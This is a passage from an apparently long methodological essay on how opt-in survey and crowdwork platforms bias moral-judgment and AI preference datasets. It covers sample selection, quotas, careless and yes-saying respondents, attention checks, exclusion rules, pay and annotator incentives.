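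Well-established patterns, such as men's greater support for Donald Trump and Black Americans' political leanings, appeared only in the more representative samples. One possible reason is that some respondents in the other samples misreported their sex or race. If a fair number did, differences between groups would look smaller than they are, and weighting by sex or race wouldn't fix this because it would give some of the false entries more influence.

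This also makes it hard to say who was on Mechanical Turk in its last years. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reviews early studies, which found a varied group that leaned liberal and included very few older adults. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) ran the same survey of Americans on three platforms in 2024, paying respondents $1.15 on each. The average age was 32 on Mechanical Turk and 37 on Connect. Of the Mechanical Turk respondents, 77% said they were men, compared with 46% on Connect and 38% on Prolific. Either the site had become mostly male or many of the 77% weren't telling the truth. Kay also notes that about 40% of Mechanical Turk participants in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues reported lying in surveys on the site.

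#### Trouble with the yardstick

In all nine samples, Republicans' answers were further from the ANES benchmark than other people's, particularly on gun control. Opt-in platforms may attract unusual Republicans, but the benchmark dates from 2020 and the answers from 2022 and 2023, so some of the difference could be a real change of opinion.

The ANES also depends on people agreeing to take part. Verasight, a survey company, argues that selective refusal affects probability samples too, including the ANES. It cites an analysis by Enns and Rothschild of 355 surveys of likely voters from the last two months before the 2020 presidential election. The 81 surveys with probability samples had an average error of 6%, more than the opt-in surveys, and all of them overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Verasight has an obvious interest in this argument, but 81 errors in the same direction are hard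 to attribute to chance. If politically engaged people are overrepresented in both the ANES and an opt-in sample, the two can agree closely and both be wrong.

### The same quotas on three opt-in samples

Pew Research Center's 2021 comparison avoids part of this difficulty by using benchmarks from government surveys and records. It also tests quotas fairly, because all three opt-in samples had the same quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. One of these samples came from a marketplace, one from a single panel and one from a mixture. Together with three probability panels, they covered 29,937 adults, and Pew weighted all six samples the same way.

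The opt-in samples missed the benchmarks by averages of 6.4, 6.1 and 5.0 points, and the probability panels by 2.3, 3.0 and 2.5. Even the least accurate panel was, on average, 2 points closer than the most accurate opt-in sample. The opt-in samples were each off by more than 5 points on 11 to 17 of the 28 benchmarks, compared with 2 to 5 for the probability panels.

On the 25 benchmarks available for subgroups, the opt-in samples were off by 6.4 points for all adults, but by 11.2 for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. The probability panels were off by 3.6 points for both subgroups. A researcher who used an opt-in sample to compare the moral views of young Americans with those of adults in general might mistake the larger error among the young for a generation gap.

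Selection causes only part of the error in opt-in samples. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions. The share was 15% among those under 30 and 19% among Hispanic respondents. On the probability panels, it was between 1% and 2% for each group. Similarly large shares of opt-in respondents claimed to receive three or more of four government benefits, a combination that almost nobody has. Pew concludes that much of the error comes from "bogus respondents" who make little or no effort to answer truthfully. Their false answers belong to the answering term of the identity. These respondents may also misstate their age or ethnicity, so a quota for young Hispanic adults could fill up with people who are neither young nor Hispanic.

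Opt-in samples were more accurate than probability panels on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 election. Two of them came within 1 point of actual turnout and the third was 3 points too high, while every probability panel was much further off. Together with the election surveys that Verasight cites, this is a reason not to assume that probability samples are correct. Opt-in samples may do better on elections than on other topics, though, because pollsters can adjust their samples to how people voted last time.

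### What quotas on age and sex leave uncorrected

The selection formula makes the limits of quotas exact. Divide the population into groups by age and sex, and let W be each group's share of the population. If a researcher fills every quota perfectly, the remaining bias is

Σ W × Cov(*p*, *y*) / E(*p*)

with the covariance and the average now taken inside each group, and the results added up over all the groups. Quotas remove the part of the bias that comes from having too many young people or too many women. Inside each group, selection carries on as before.

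Suppose half the people in every age and sex group are religious, and 20% of religious people and 60% of non-religious people think assisted dying is acceptable. The figure for the whole population is then 40%. If non-religious people are twice as likely to join a platform, the figure in an unadjusted sample is about 47%. Perfect quotas on age and sex don't change this, because religious people are underrepresented by the same amount in every group.

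Quotas can even make an estimate worse. If a platform's excess of young people pushes approval up by 5 points and its excess of people who trust institutions pushes it down by 4, the errors nearly cancel and the estimate is only 1 point too high. A quota on age removes the first error but leaves the second, so the estimate becomes 4 points too low. Bailey (2018) makes the equivalent point that weighting cannot correct bias from unmeasured traits and may make it worse.

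The traits most likely to bias a dataset are those that affect both whether people join a platform and what moral opinions they hold, such as politics. *Hybrid Panels* warns that people recruited through Prolific tend to be young, left-leaning and highly educated. The Sentience Institute found that an American Prolific sample closely matching the census on age and sex was still more educated, more liberal and more used to AI than a sample from several larger panels. Such a sample will lean liberal on questions about welfare, guns or policing, even if it matches the census on age.

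*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that Prolific's quotas for American samples can include political affiliation, so a researcher can correct the number of Republicans. The Republicans recruited may still not be typical, and the extra distance that Stagnaro and colleagues found among Republicans on all nine samples suggests that they often aren't.

Religious imbalance is harder to see, because dataset builders who never ask about religion can't know that anything is missing. Religion also bears directly on topics that moral datasets cover, such as abortion, sex, blasphemy and the end of life. Pew began weighting its panel on religion and volunteering after a study in which it gave the same 56 questions to nine opt-in samples (Pew Research Center, 2016). Its panel still contains too many civically engaged people, as the turnout figures show, but Pew at least has the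 measurements to check for the problem.

Familiarity with AI matters most for preference datasets. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may be impatient with warnings that a newcomer finds reassuring, and so might choose the blunter reply about the father's blood-pressure pills. People who earn money by answering surveys on a computer have had more chance than most to get to know these tools. The census has no data on chatbot use, so researchers who want a quota for AI use would need to take the target figure from another survey.

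Education can also distort comparisons between countries. *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study of 95 countries which found that higher education, rather than wealth, made people culturally more similar to Western nations. If online panels in poorer countries recruit too many graduates, they will look more Western than the general population. If the Kenyan panel in the nurse example had too many graduates, the true gap between Kenya and Canada could be wider than 13 points.

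Using one company in both countries wouldn't necessarily hold selection constant, because the same company can recruit casual respondents in one country and near-professionals in another. *Polling Across Borders* compared two survey platforms, Lucid and Morning Consult, in Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States. Similar and generally high shares of respondents passed the attention filters everywhere, but the share who took surveys very frequently varied greatly between countries.

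## Careless, dishonest and unstable answers

Even if a platform supplies a typical sample of Kenyans, the resulting figure can be misleading, because some respondents might skim the question about the nurse, misunderstand it, or give an answer they don't believe. These errors belong to the answering term of the accounting identity. They usually have little effect on the measured popularity of common opinions, but they can make a rare opinion look several times more popular than it is.

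### How researchers check answers

Researchers can't grade a moral judgment as right or wrong, so they test participants on questions that have correct answers and assume that people who answer these carefully also answer the rest carefully.

Attention checks test whether people are reading the survey. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) used two in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*. The first was a paragraph telling people to answer "2" to one opinion question, add 3 to that number and enter the result as their answer to the next question. The second, placed in a personality scale, was a statement that the respondent wasn't paying attention to the survey. Only "strongly disagree" counted as a pass, so a careful person who chose "disagree" would fail. A pass means only that someone was reading at that moment. Experienced respondents may also learn to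 recognise the checks, and some AI tools can pass them.

Minimum completion times catch people who finished too quickly to have read the survey. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) required at least three minutes for 106 items and a 75-second video, which leaves about one second per item. A minimum that low catches only people who rush extremely, and misses those who click at random while doing other things. Researchers also look for straight-lining, meaning long runs of the same answer, but in a moral judgment dataset someone who calls ten cruel acts wrong in a row may well be answering sincerely.

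Peer and colleagues measured comprehension by asking people to summarise the instructions for two tasks in their own words. One set of instructions ended by telling people to ignore everything above and report seeing no faces in a picture, however many it contained. Summaries are harder to fake than multiple-choice answers, but they penalise people who write poorly, and someone who understands the instructions may still misread a dilemma.

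To test honesty, the same team offered a small bonus for each number puzzle people said they had solved, and made one puzzle impossible. Another method is a trap question about something almost nobody has done. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked American opt-in respondents whether they had ever visited the International Space Station, and 10% said yes. Trap questions catch people who say yes to everything but miss those who always say no.

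Neither method detects whether people misrepresent their values. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that respondents from Qualtrics and Pollfish, two survey suppliers, gave more socially desirable answers than those from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, even after strict exclusions. Someone paying full attention might still overstate their disapproval of the nurse to look good.

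Consistency checks repeat a question or ask it in reverse. They miss people who remember their first answer, and people who choose the same answer for every item can score well on them. Peer and colleagues used a standard index of consistency on which 1 is perfect and 0 means that a person's answers are unrelated. On a scale with some reversed items, Mechanical Turk workers who passed both attention checks scored 0.94 and those who failed scored −0.12. On a risk-taking scale with no reversed items, respondents who failed the checks were often more consistent than those who passed. On its questions about ethical risks, respondents from the panel company Dynata scored 0.54 if they had passed and 0.89 if they had failed.

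The checks also overlap only partly. In Peer and colleagues' first study, correlations between the attention, comprehension and honesty measures ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. About 21% of people who passed both attention checks still claimed to have solved the impossible puzzle, compared with 38% of those who failed at least one.

### Pass rates on different platforms

Peer and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 Americans in two studies. The first, in September 2020, used no quality filters. It included Qualtrics Panels, which gets respondents from other companies' panels, and two samples from Mechanical Turk, one recruited directly and one through CloudResearch's interface.

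| Source, September 2020 | Passed both attention checks | Summarised both tasks correctly | Didn't claim the impossible puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch | 46.6% | 45% | 55% |
| Mechanical Turk | 45.5% | 42% | 55% |
| Qualtrics Panels | 22.5% | 52% | 78% |
| Dynata | 22.1% | 51% | 69% |

Prolific ranked first on every measure, but the order of the other platforms varied by measure. Qualtrics, for example, ranked near the bottom for attention but second for honesty.

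Three of the five authors worked for Prolific, including its chief executive. An early version of the paper suggested that researchers' use of other platforms reflected "a market failure". *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) disputes this remark. According to Douglas and colleagues, CloudResearch's team objected that the Prolific team had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. Peer and colleagues then ran the second study in March 2021 with filters on.

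The filters closed most of the gap between Prolific and CloudResearch. Gordon (2021), one of the Prolific authors, reports in an article for the company that between 85% and 87% of people on these two platforms summarised both tasks correctly, compared with 59% on Mechanical Turk. At least 86% passed the attention checks on Prolific and CloudResearch, compared with 68% on Mechanical Turk. The second study also advertised a well-paid future survey to participants, with an age range set to exclude each of them. A programming error hid the age range from women, so only the men's answers are usable. Of the men on Mechanical Turk, 42.5% falsely claimed to qualify, compared with 10.5% on CloudResearch and 7.1% on Prolific.

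Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform, compared five sources of respondents. They counted respondents as high quality if they failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, had a unique IP address and location, and met a few other conditions. The share who qualified was 68% on Prolific, 62% on Mechanical Turk with CloudResearch's filters, 53% both on Qualtrics and among students earning course credit, and 26% on Mechanical Turk alone.

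That last figure depends heavily on the choice of checks. On Mechanical Turk, 94% selected "strongly agree" when told to and 98% could multiply 3 by 4, but only 53% had a unique location and only 54% vouched for their own answers. A researcher who used only the two easy checks would have kept nearly everyone. Asking one question twice within the survey was more revealing. The two answers correlated at 0.54 on Mechanical Turk and at 0.87 or 0.88 on the other three paid sources.

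These rankings are out of date because Mechanical Turk has closed and participant pools change even on open platforms. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* cites an earlier study by Peer that found no difference in quality between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. It also cites several reports that bad answers on Mechanical Turk became much more common from mid-2018.

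In autumn 2025, Raynes and Marlar (2025, *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*) checked 2,220 members of a probability panel run by Gallup, an American polling firm, for 21 warning flags. That spring, they had checked 7,069 people from seven opt-in vendors for most of the same flags. The flags included finishing in under a third of the median time, typing gibberish and reporting two different household sizes. Panel members averaged 0.7 flags and opt-in respondents 1.9. Only 3% of panel members had four or more flags, compared with 18% of opt-in respondents.

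The biggest difference was in straight-lining, which one measure flagged in 5% of panel members and 23% of opt-in respondents. Both authors work for Gallup, which benefits if its panel looks good, but they also report flags on which the panel did worse. For example, 7% of panel members took more than ten times the median time, compared with 3% of opt-in respondents. The two questionnaires weren't identical. The results also pool all seven vendors, so one vendor may have been far better than another.

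### People, bots or bad surveys

Researchers disagree about where poor answers come from. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* traces the dispute to a 2022 paper by Webb and Tangney, who reported that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans and blamed bots for the rest. In 2024 Cuskley and Sulik replied that Webb and Tangney were themselves largely at fault because they had used raw data, counted people who never finished, paid too little for a long and boring task, and treated failed attention checks as evidence of bots. Sulik expects 5 to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

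In 2026 Jaffe and colleagues, including CloudResearch's co-founder Leib Litman, argued that the supposed bots were mostly people abroad. They showed Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor answers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. They also interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found people trading worker accounts on Facebook.

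This is good evidence about Mechanical Turk between 2018 and 2023, when the team did the research. It doesn't show how many bad answers come from software now. Litman's company also sells tools for screening respondents. The three explanations can all apply to the same dataset. A shorter, clearer survey would help bored respondents, but it wouldn't stop someone with a bought account, who might answer carefully and still add an Indian opinion to a sample of Americans.

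### What carelessness does to recorded values

Let *c* be the share of respondents who answer carelessly. Then

observed share = (1 − *c*) × true share + *c* × share among careless answers

where the true share is the one found among careful respondents. Suppose careless people click at random between yes and no, so that half of them say yes:

| True share saying yes | Observed with 5% careless | Observed with 30% careless |
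|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.5% | 57% |
| 4% | 6.3% | 17.8% |

On a two-option question, random clicking pulls every figure towards 50%, and the figures furthest from 50% move most. If 30% of respondents were careless, a 60% majority would fall to 57%, while apparent support for a view held by 4% would rise to about 18%. About five in six of the people who appeared to hold that view would be clicking at random. If 4% of people held the view in both Canada and Kenya, but 5% of respondents were careless on the Canadian platform and 30% on the Kenyan one, the countries would seem to differ by 11.5 points.

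Something like this probably happened in December 2023, when an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center put the same question to its probability panel a month later and got 3%. In the opt-in poll, 48% of under-30s also said that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% on Pew's panel. If Pew's figures are right and carelessness explains the whole difference on abortion, the formula puts *c* at about a third or more for the poll's under-30s, even if every careless respondent picked one of the anti-abortion answers. Selection could instead account for some of the gap.

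#### Choices, agreement and correlations

In a preference dataset, random clicking makes preferences look weaker without reversing them. Suppose 80% of careful people prefer the reply that tells the father to call his doctor. If 30% of respondents click at random, the recorded share is 71%. Reward models commonly treat the logarithm of the odds as the difference in quality between two replies, and that difference falls from 1.39 to 0.90, or by about a third. A majority of five respondents would favour the doctor reply 85% of the time instead of 94%.

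Agreement between raters falls faster, because one careless person is enough to spoil a pair. If two careful people agree on a yes-or-no item with probability *a*, then two people drawn from the whole pool agree with probability

(1 − *c*)² × *a* + [1 − (1 − *c*)²] × ½

If two attentive workers agree 90% of the time (*a* = 90%), agreement across the pool is 86% when 5% of workers are careless and 70% when 30% are careless. A fully attentive pool that split 82 to 18 on every item would also agree about 70% of the time, so a researcher can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether workers held different views or answered carelessly.

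Random answers normally weaken a real correlation between items, but they can create a false one when the views are rare. Suppose 4% of careful people hold each of two unusual moral views, and holding one is unrelated to holding the other. If 30% of the sample answers yes or no at random, the two views will correlate at 0.30, because the same careless people supply most of the yes answers to both. Even 5% careless respondents produce a correlation of 0.17. A researcher might then wrongly infer that a shared moral outlook explains the correlation.

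#### Saying yes to everything

Many careless respondents don't click at random. Someone who hopes to qualify for more paid surveys has a reason to say yes, since a no may end the survey early. Suppose that 60% of people think the nurse did wrong and 40% think the act was acceptable, that 30% of respondents are careless, and that 80% of the careless say yes to any question. A majority will then say yes whether the survey asks "Was this wrong?" (66%) or "Was this acceptable?" (52%).

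Asking half the sample each version gives an average of 57% for "wrong", the same figure that random clicking would have produced. Balanced wording removes the lean towards yes but not the pull towards 50%. Without balanced wording, even common opinions can shift noticeably. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found that bogus respondents could move approval ratings by several percentage points.

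Yes-saying also helps explain why careless respondents are counted in the wrong demographic groups. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, so a person who says yes to everything may be recorded as Hispanic, as Pew Research Center points out. In an opt-in survey from 2022, 24% of respondents who said they were Hispanic also claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of other respondents.

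### People who contradict themselves

People who read carefully and answer honestly can still give a different answer a week later. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) asked Prolific members in the UK and US to rate the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In each dilemma, sacrificing one person would save others. The analysis included only the 241 people who passed an attention check every time.

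Between the first two rounds, 48% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, going from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. The reversal rate was 6% in a scenario where a surgeon could kill one patient to give organs to five others, and 20% in one where someone could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one.

New reasons don't seem to explain the reversals. People who reversed a judgment once had more than seven times the odds of reversing again in the third round, whereas someone persuaded by a good argument should stay persuaded. Rehren also reanalysed a panel that had rated general moral statements two and a half years apart. Between 13% and 20% of those ratings reversed, depending on the type of statement, which isn't much more than the share of dilemma judgments that reversed within a week. If people were steadily changing their minds, far more ratings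 should have reversed over the longer gap.

Preference datasets have the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was more harmful than the other. In the other three pairs, both requests meant the same thing, and the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that differed mainly in its technical wording.

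Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100, but a greeting like "Hi there!" has no obvious right score. In another 14 cases, people seemed to form a view on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like errors in doing the task.

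The sorting relied on the researchers' interpretation, and inattention surely explains some of the contradictions, since nobody can prove that a respondent read every item. But Rehren's participants had passed three attention checks, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed theirs. A person torn between two considerations may answer based on whichever comes to mind first. Moving to a platform with more attentive respondents wouldn't prevent that, and removing everyone who wavers would make hard questions look easy in the dataset.

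### Whom to exclude

Excluding careless respondents can work very well. Mercer compared three ways of doing it, using 11,114 American opt-in respondents from November 2024. Before any exclusions, 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Removing the 18% of respondents who failed at least one of four trap questions cut this to 1%. A CloudResearch screening service cut it to 2% but failed nearly half the sample.

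The third method kept only people whose names and addresses matched a voter register. It removed 64% of respondents but raised the share of yes-sayers to 12%, because people who refused to give their details had answered more carefully than those who agreed. A study of the nurse question that used this method would have excluded many of the privacy-minded people most likely to condemn the nurse.

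Excluding bogus respondents can also make an estimate less accurate. The sample overstated Democratic support in the 2024 election, and all three methods slightly increased the error. Mercer's explanation is that bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, in this case Donald Trump, so their answers had partly offset the sample's Democratic lean.

Excluding people who fail an attention check may help with one question but not another, even when the sample and the check are the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents click at random, and 180 of the 900 careful ones left school early. The check catches 80 of the random clickers, but it also wrongly fails 30% of the careful people who left school early and 5% of the other careful people, perhaps because its instructions are long and convoluted. It then removes 90 careful people and only 80 careless ones.

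Now suppose that 70% of the early leavers and 40% of the others call some act wrong, so the true figure is 46%. The full sample gives 46.4% and the filtered sample 44.8%, so filtering makes the estimate worse. For a rare view that 4% of both groups hold, the full sample gives 8.6% and the filtered sample 5.1%, which is much closer to the truth. The case for excluding people who fail the check is therefore strongest for rare views, and weakest for evenly divided questions on which those people have distinctive opinions.

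Failing a single attention check is also weak evidence that someone is careless. In Rehren's study, 68 of the 356 people who returned for the second round failed its attention check, although apparently all of them had passed a similar one the week before. Stagnaro and colleagues found that using two early checks did little harm to representativeness, which supports mild filtering. Removing only people who fail both would keep many who had a momentary lapse.

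Filtering out inconsistent raters is even riskier. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters had given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Such a filter could remove people for being lenient, and models trained on the resulting dataset would refuse more.

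Raynes and Marlar recommend comparing results with and without flagged respondents before excluding anyone. Dataset builders could let others do the same by publishing every answer along with its flags. If leaving out the flagged respondents shrank the gap between Canada and Kenya, a reader could check whether those respondents had been clicking at random or held unusual views.

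## Pay, approval rules and experienced workers

People have less reason to read carefully if skimming earns them the same money. Someone answering the question about the nurse may also wonder whether the researcher could refuse to pay, and whether they would lose later work if that happened. Platforms have different rules on both, so the same people could give different answers on different platforms.

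### What a worker gains and risks

On Prolific, the researcher sets one fixed reward for everyone who completes a study. It must come to at least £6 or $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends £9 or $12. Prolific's *Underpaying studies* explains that the company calculates the rate from the median time participants actually took. If a £2 study advertised as taking 20 minutes takes 40, the rate falls from £6 an hour to £3. The researcher has to make up the difference, and Prolific suspends researchers who don't.

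Mechanical Turk had no hourly minimum. In its *Participation Agreement*, Amazon Mechanical Turk disclaimed control over pay and responsibility for settling disputes. A requester could reject work for "good cause", which cancelled the payment, and the worker could only write to the requester, who might not reply. Under the agreement, requesters also owned an answer as soon as a worker produced it, so a researcher could apparently still use a moral judgment after rejecting it.

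| | Mechanical Turk, until September 2026 | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | None per hour | £6 or $8 an hour |
| Grounds for refusing payment | "Good cause", in the requester's opinion | Listed reasons, including failed attention checks and exceptional speed |
| If the researcher does nothing | Worker gets paid after 30 days | Participant gets paid after 21 days |
| If the worker gives up partway | No pay, no effect on approval score | No pay, no effect on standing |
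| What rejections do to later work | Lower approval score, possible blocking by the requester | No access to later rounds of the same study, removal after too many |

A rejection on Mechanical Turk could cost a worker much more than the reward. Requesters commonly admitted only workers with approval scores above 95%, and staying above that takes more than 19 approved tasks for every rejected one. A worker near the threshold who had a 50-cent task rejected for an odd answer could also lose access to many better-paid tasks.

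Other kinds of platform create different risks. Community Alignment's annotators were well paid, so they could lose a good job if they repeatedly failed audits. On opt-in panels, researchers generally don't pay for people who fail the screening questions, so members have a reason to claim whatever trait they think a survey requires. Prolific requires researchers to pay anyone screened out at least £0.10, which does little to reduce that temptation. Volunteers have no money at stake.

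Pay also affects who takes part. Prolific's guidance cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025), who found that the lowest rate people will accept is correlated with their attention span, demographics and economic preferences. To avoid a narrow sample, the research suggests paying roughly $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for half-hour studies. Even Prolific's recommended rate is below both figures.

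### Hurrying and half-attention

When a study pays a fixed reward, workers can earn more per hour by finishing faster. If a study pays $2 for an expected 15 minutes, someone who skims it in five earns the equivalent of $24 an hour, provided another study is available. A worker can also leave the survey open while doing something else.

The most detailed evidence here comes from a memory and attention task, not from moral questions. In *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, Albert and Smilek (2023) gave the same task to about 80 people from each platform in November 2022. Participants watched a series of grids, each containing four shapes. From time to time a single shape appeared, and they had to show where it had been in the last grid. They did this 80 times over about 25 minutes. They were occasionally asked during the task whether their mind had been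 wandering, and in a final questionnaire whether they had been using other media, with a promise that honest answers would not be penalized.

In this first experiment, Mechanical Turk workers needed an approval score above 95% and more than 100 completed tasks. They received $6.25 for about 45 minutes, while Prolific participants received £5.75. Albert and Smilek repeated the experiment in July 2023 with stricter entry rules and higher pay on Mechanical Turk. They set the new pay to match the purchasing power of £5.75.

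| Mechanical Turk compared with Prolific | November 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks required and pay on Mechanical Turk | Over 100, $6.25 | Over 1,000, $8.40 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.05 times as high | 0.38 times as high |
| Odds of reporting a wandering mind | 4.4 times as high | No significant difference |
| Odds of reporting use of other media | 19.8 times as high | 5.3 times as high |
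| Average time from accepting to submitting | 70 minutes against 44 | 68 minutes against 44 |

If a typical Prolific participant was right 90% of the time, these odds would mean that a typical Mechanical Turk worker was right about 31% of the time in the first experiment and 77% in the second. The gap in accuracy clearly narrowed but did not close, while the apparent narrowing of the gap in media use could be due to chance.

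Albert and Smilek changed both pay and entry rules in their second experiment, including adding a 95% approval requirement on Prolific, so it's unclear which change helped. According to Prolific's guidance, a controlled study by Ritchey and colleagues (2023) on both platforms found that higher pay reduced drop-out and improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. But higher pay may also attract people who lie to qualify. In Albert and Smilek's second experiment, many Mechanical Turk workers passed a screening question that limited the study to ages 18 to 35, then later gave an age outside that range.

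The Mechanical Turk workers were less accurate even though they took longer. Many had other media on, so a minimum completion time would probably not have screened them out.

The experiment was originally about risk. Half the participants lost points for 80% of their mistakes, and the other half for 20%. The higher risk improved accuracy among Mechanical Turk workers in 2022 but had no significant effect on Prolific, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on the platform. The Mechanical Turk result may well have been a fluke, because those workers hadn't noticed that their risk was higher and the effect disappeared in 2023.

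Albert and Smilek suggest that Prolific's explicit rule allowing researchers to refuse payment for failed attention checks might explain the remaining gap. The rule could make people concentrate, or make them reluctant to admit that they hadn't. On Mechanical Turk, people who described themselves as absent-minded tended to do worse on the task, but this link was generally weaker on Prolific. However, Mechanical Turk workers could also lose pay for not following instructions, so the two platforms' rules may not have differed enough to explain much.

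Applying these results to moral judgments is an inference, but it seems fairly safe for long or detailed questions. Someone who can't remember where a star was a few seconds ago could easily miss a detail in a scenario, such as the fact that the nurse told nobody.

### Guessing the wanted answer and joining the majority

Workers who fear having their work rejected have a reason to guess which answer the researcher wants and give it. Díaz and colleagues, however, attribute such guessing to deference rather than fear of losing money.

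In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, a study of moral judgment, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) asked 607 Mechanical Turk workers what they thought the study was testing. Only 3 mentioned the hypothesis, a link between repeated exposure and moral judgment, and another 14 mentioned changes in feeling, so few workers can have been trying to confirm the hypothesis. But workers could still suspect, without knowing the hypothesis, that a researcher expects people to condemn slapping a baby, which was one of the acts in the study.

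Paying annotators for agreement gives those in the minority a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the reply telling the father to call his doctor, and each annotator earns a bonus for matching another one chosen at random. Someone who prefers the other reply will earn the bonus 30% of the time by answering honestly and 70% of the time by choosing the doctor reply. If half of this minority switch, the recorded majority rises to 85%, and those who still answer honestly will earn the bonus only 15% of the time.

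This example shows what the incentive rewards, not how annotators behave, so the claim that they conform for money in moral and preference tasks is still an inference. Agreement can also matter without a bonus. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labellers partly for agreement with its researchers, so applicants had a reason to guess the researchers' views.

### Paying preference annotators for quality

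Checking answers against an expected one makes sense for facts. Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, found that crowd workers' judgments of whether statements were true often matched experts' judgments and improved over time. A preference may have no correct answer, so an annotator who disagrees with the expert may be careless or may have different taste.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show mathematically how much harder this makes quality control. In their model, an annotator treats a share *η* of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. For a given pair of replies, let *p* be the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first one, and *q* the chance that the expert does. The two then agree with probability

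½ + 2*η*(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½)

If a preference question splits both careful people and experts 60 to 40, an expert who checks a handful of an annotator's answers will learn almost nothing about the annotator's effort. A careful annotator would agree with the expert 52% of the time, and one who flipped a coin would agree 50% of the time. On a factual question that 98% of both groups answer the same way, the figures are 96% and 50%.

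Liu and colleagues estimated how many answers a company would need to check to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on, say, 80% or 90% of items. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, it took roughly 100 to 500 answers to bring the error down to a reasonable level, even assuming the checker knew what share of people preferred each reply. A company paying experts to check that many answers per annotator could reasonably pay them to do the labelling instead. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its choices were clear-cut.

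One proposed alternative to comparing annotators' choices with an expert's is to show annotators some items twice and see whether they choose the same reply. This doesn't penalise unusual taste, since someone who consistently prefers blunt replies scores as well as someone who consistently prefers cautious ones. In the proposal's calculations, this method usually needed fewer checks than comparison with an expert, especially where opinion was closely divided.

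Repeating items is also an imperfect check, because a person who always picks the longer reply without reading either will look perfectly consistent, while an honest person who is torn will not. If a company expects careful people to contradict themselves on 5% of repeated items, an otherwise careful person who answers a fifth of the items at random would repeat their choice 86% of the time. In Rehren's study, 86% of ratings of moral dilemmas stayed on the same side of the midpoint from one week to the next. A company applying its 5% standard to questions like these could mistake ordinary moral uncertainty for random clicking and withhold the bonus.

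Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of linking pay to the checks. One pays a bonus to annotators who pass a threshold, and the other raises pay steadily with the share of checks passed. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe effort directly. With *n* checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the threshold bonus and 1/*n* for the steady scheme. Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the loss to a quarter under the steady scheme, but only to a little under half under the threshold bonus.

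These results depend on the assumption that annotators choose only how much effort to make. In the model, they never replace their own opinion with the one an expert is likely to hold, although paying for agreement with experts gives them a reason to. For a dataset about values, it is therefore safer to base bonuses on answering repeated items consistently, because dissenters can earn them without hiding their views.

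### Meeting the same dilemma again

People who often take surveys tend to answer more carefully, Stagnaro and colleagues found, but they may also have seen the questions before. Mechanical Turk had 500,000 registered workers, but a researcher could reach perhaps a tenth of them at most at any one time. Hundreds of published papers a year drew on this group, and many used the same few dilemmas, puzzles and economic games.

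One of the most familiar is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, the respondent can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a bystander in front of it. When researchers put the problem to Mechanical Turk workers and to members of opt-in panels, 61% of the workers said they had met it before, compared with 11% of the panel members. (These figures leave out people who failed a short language test.)

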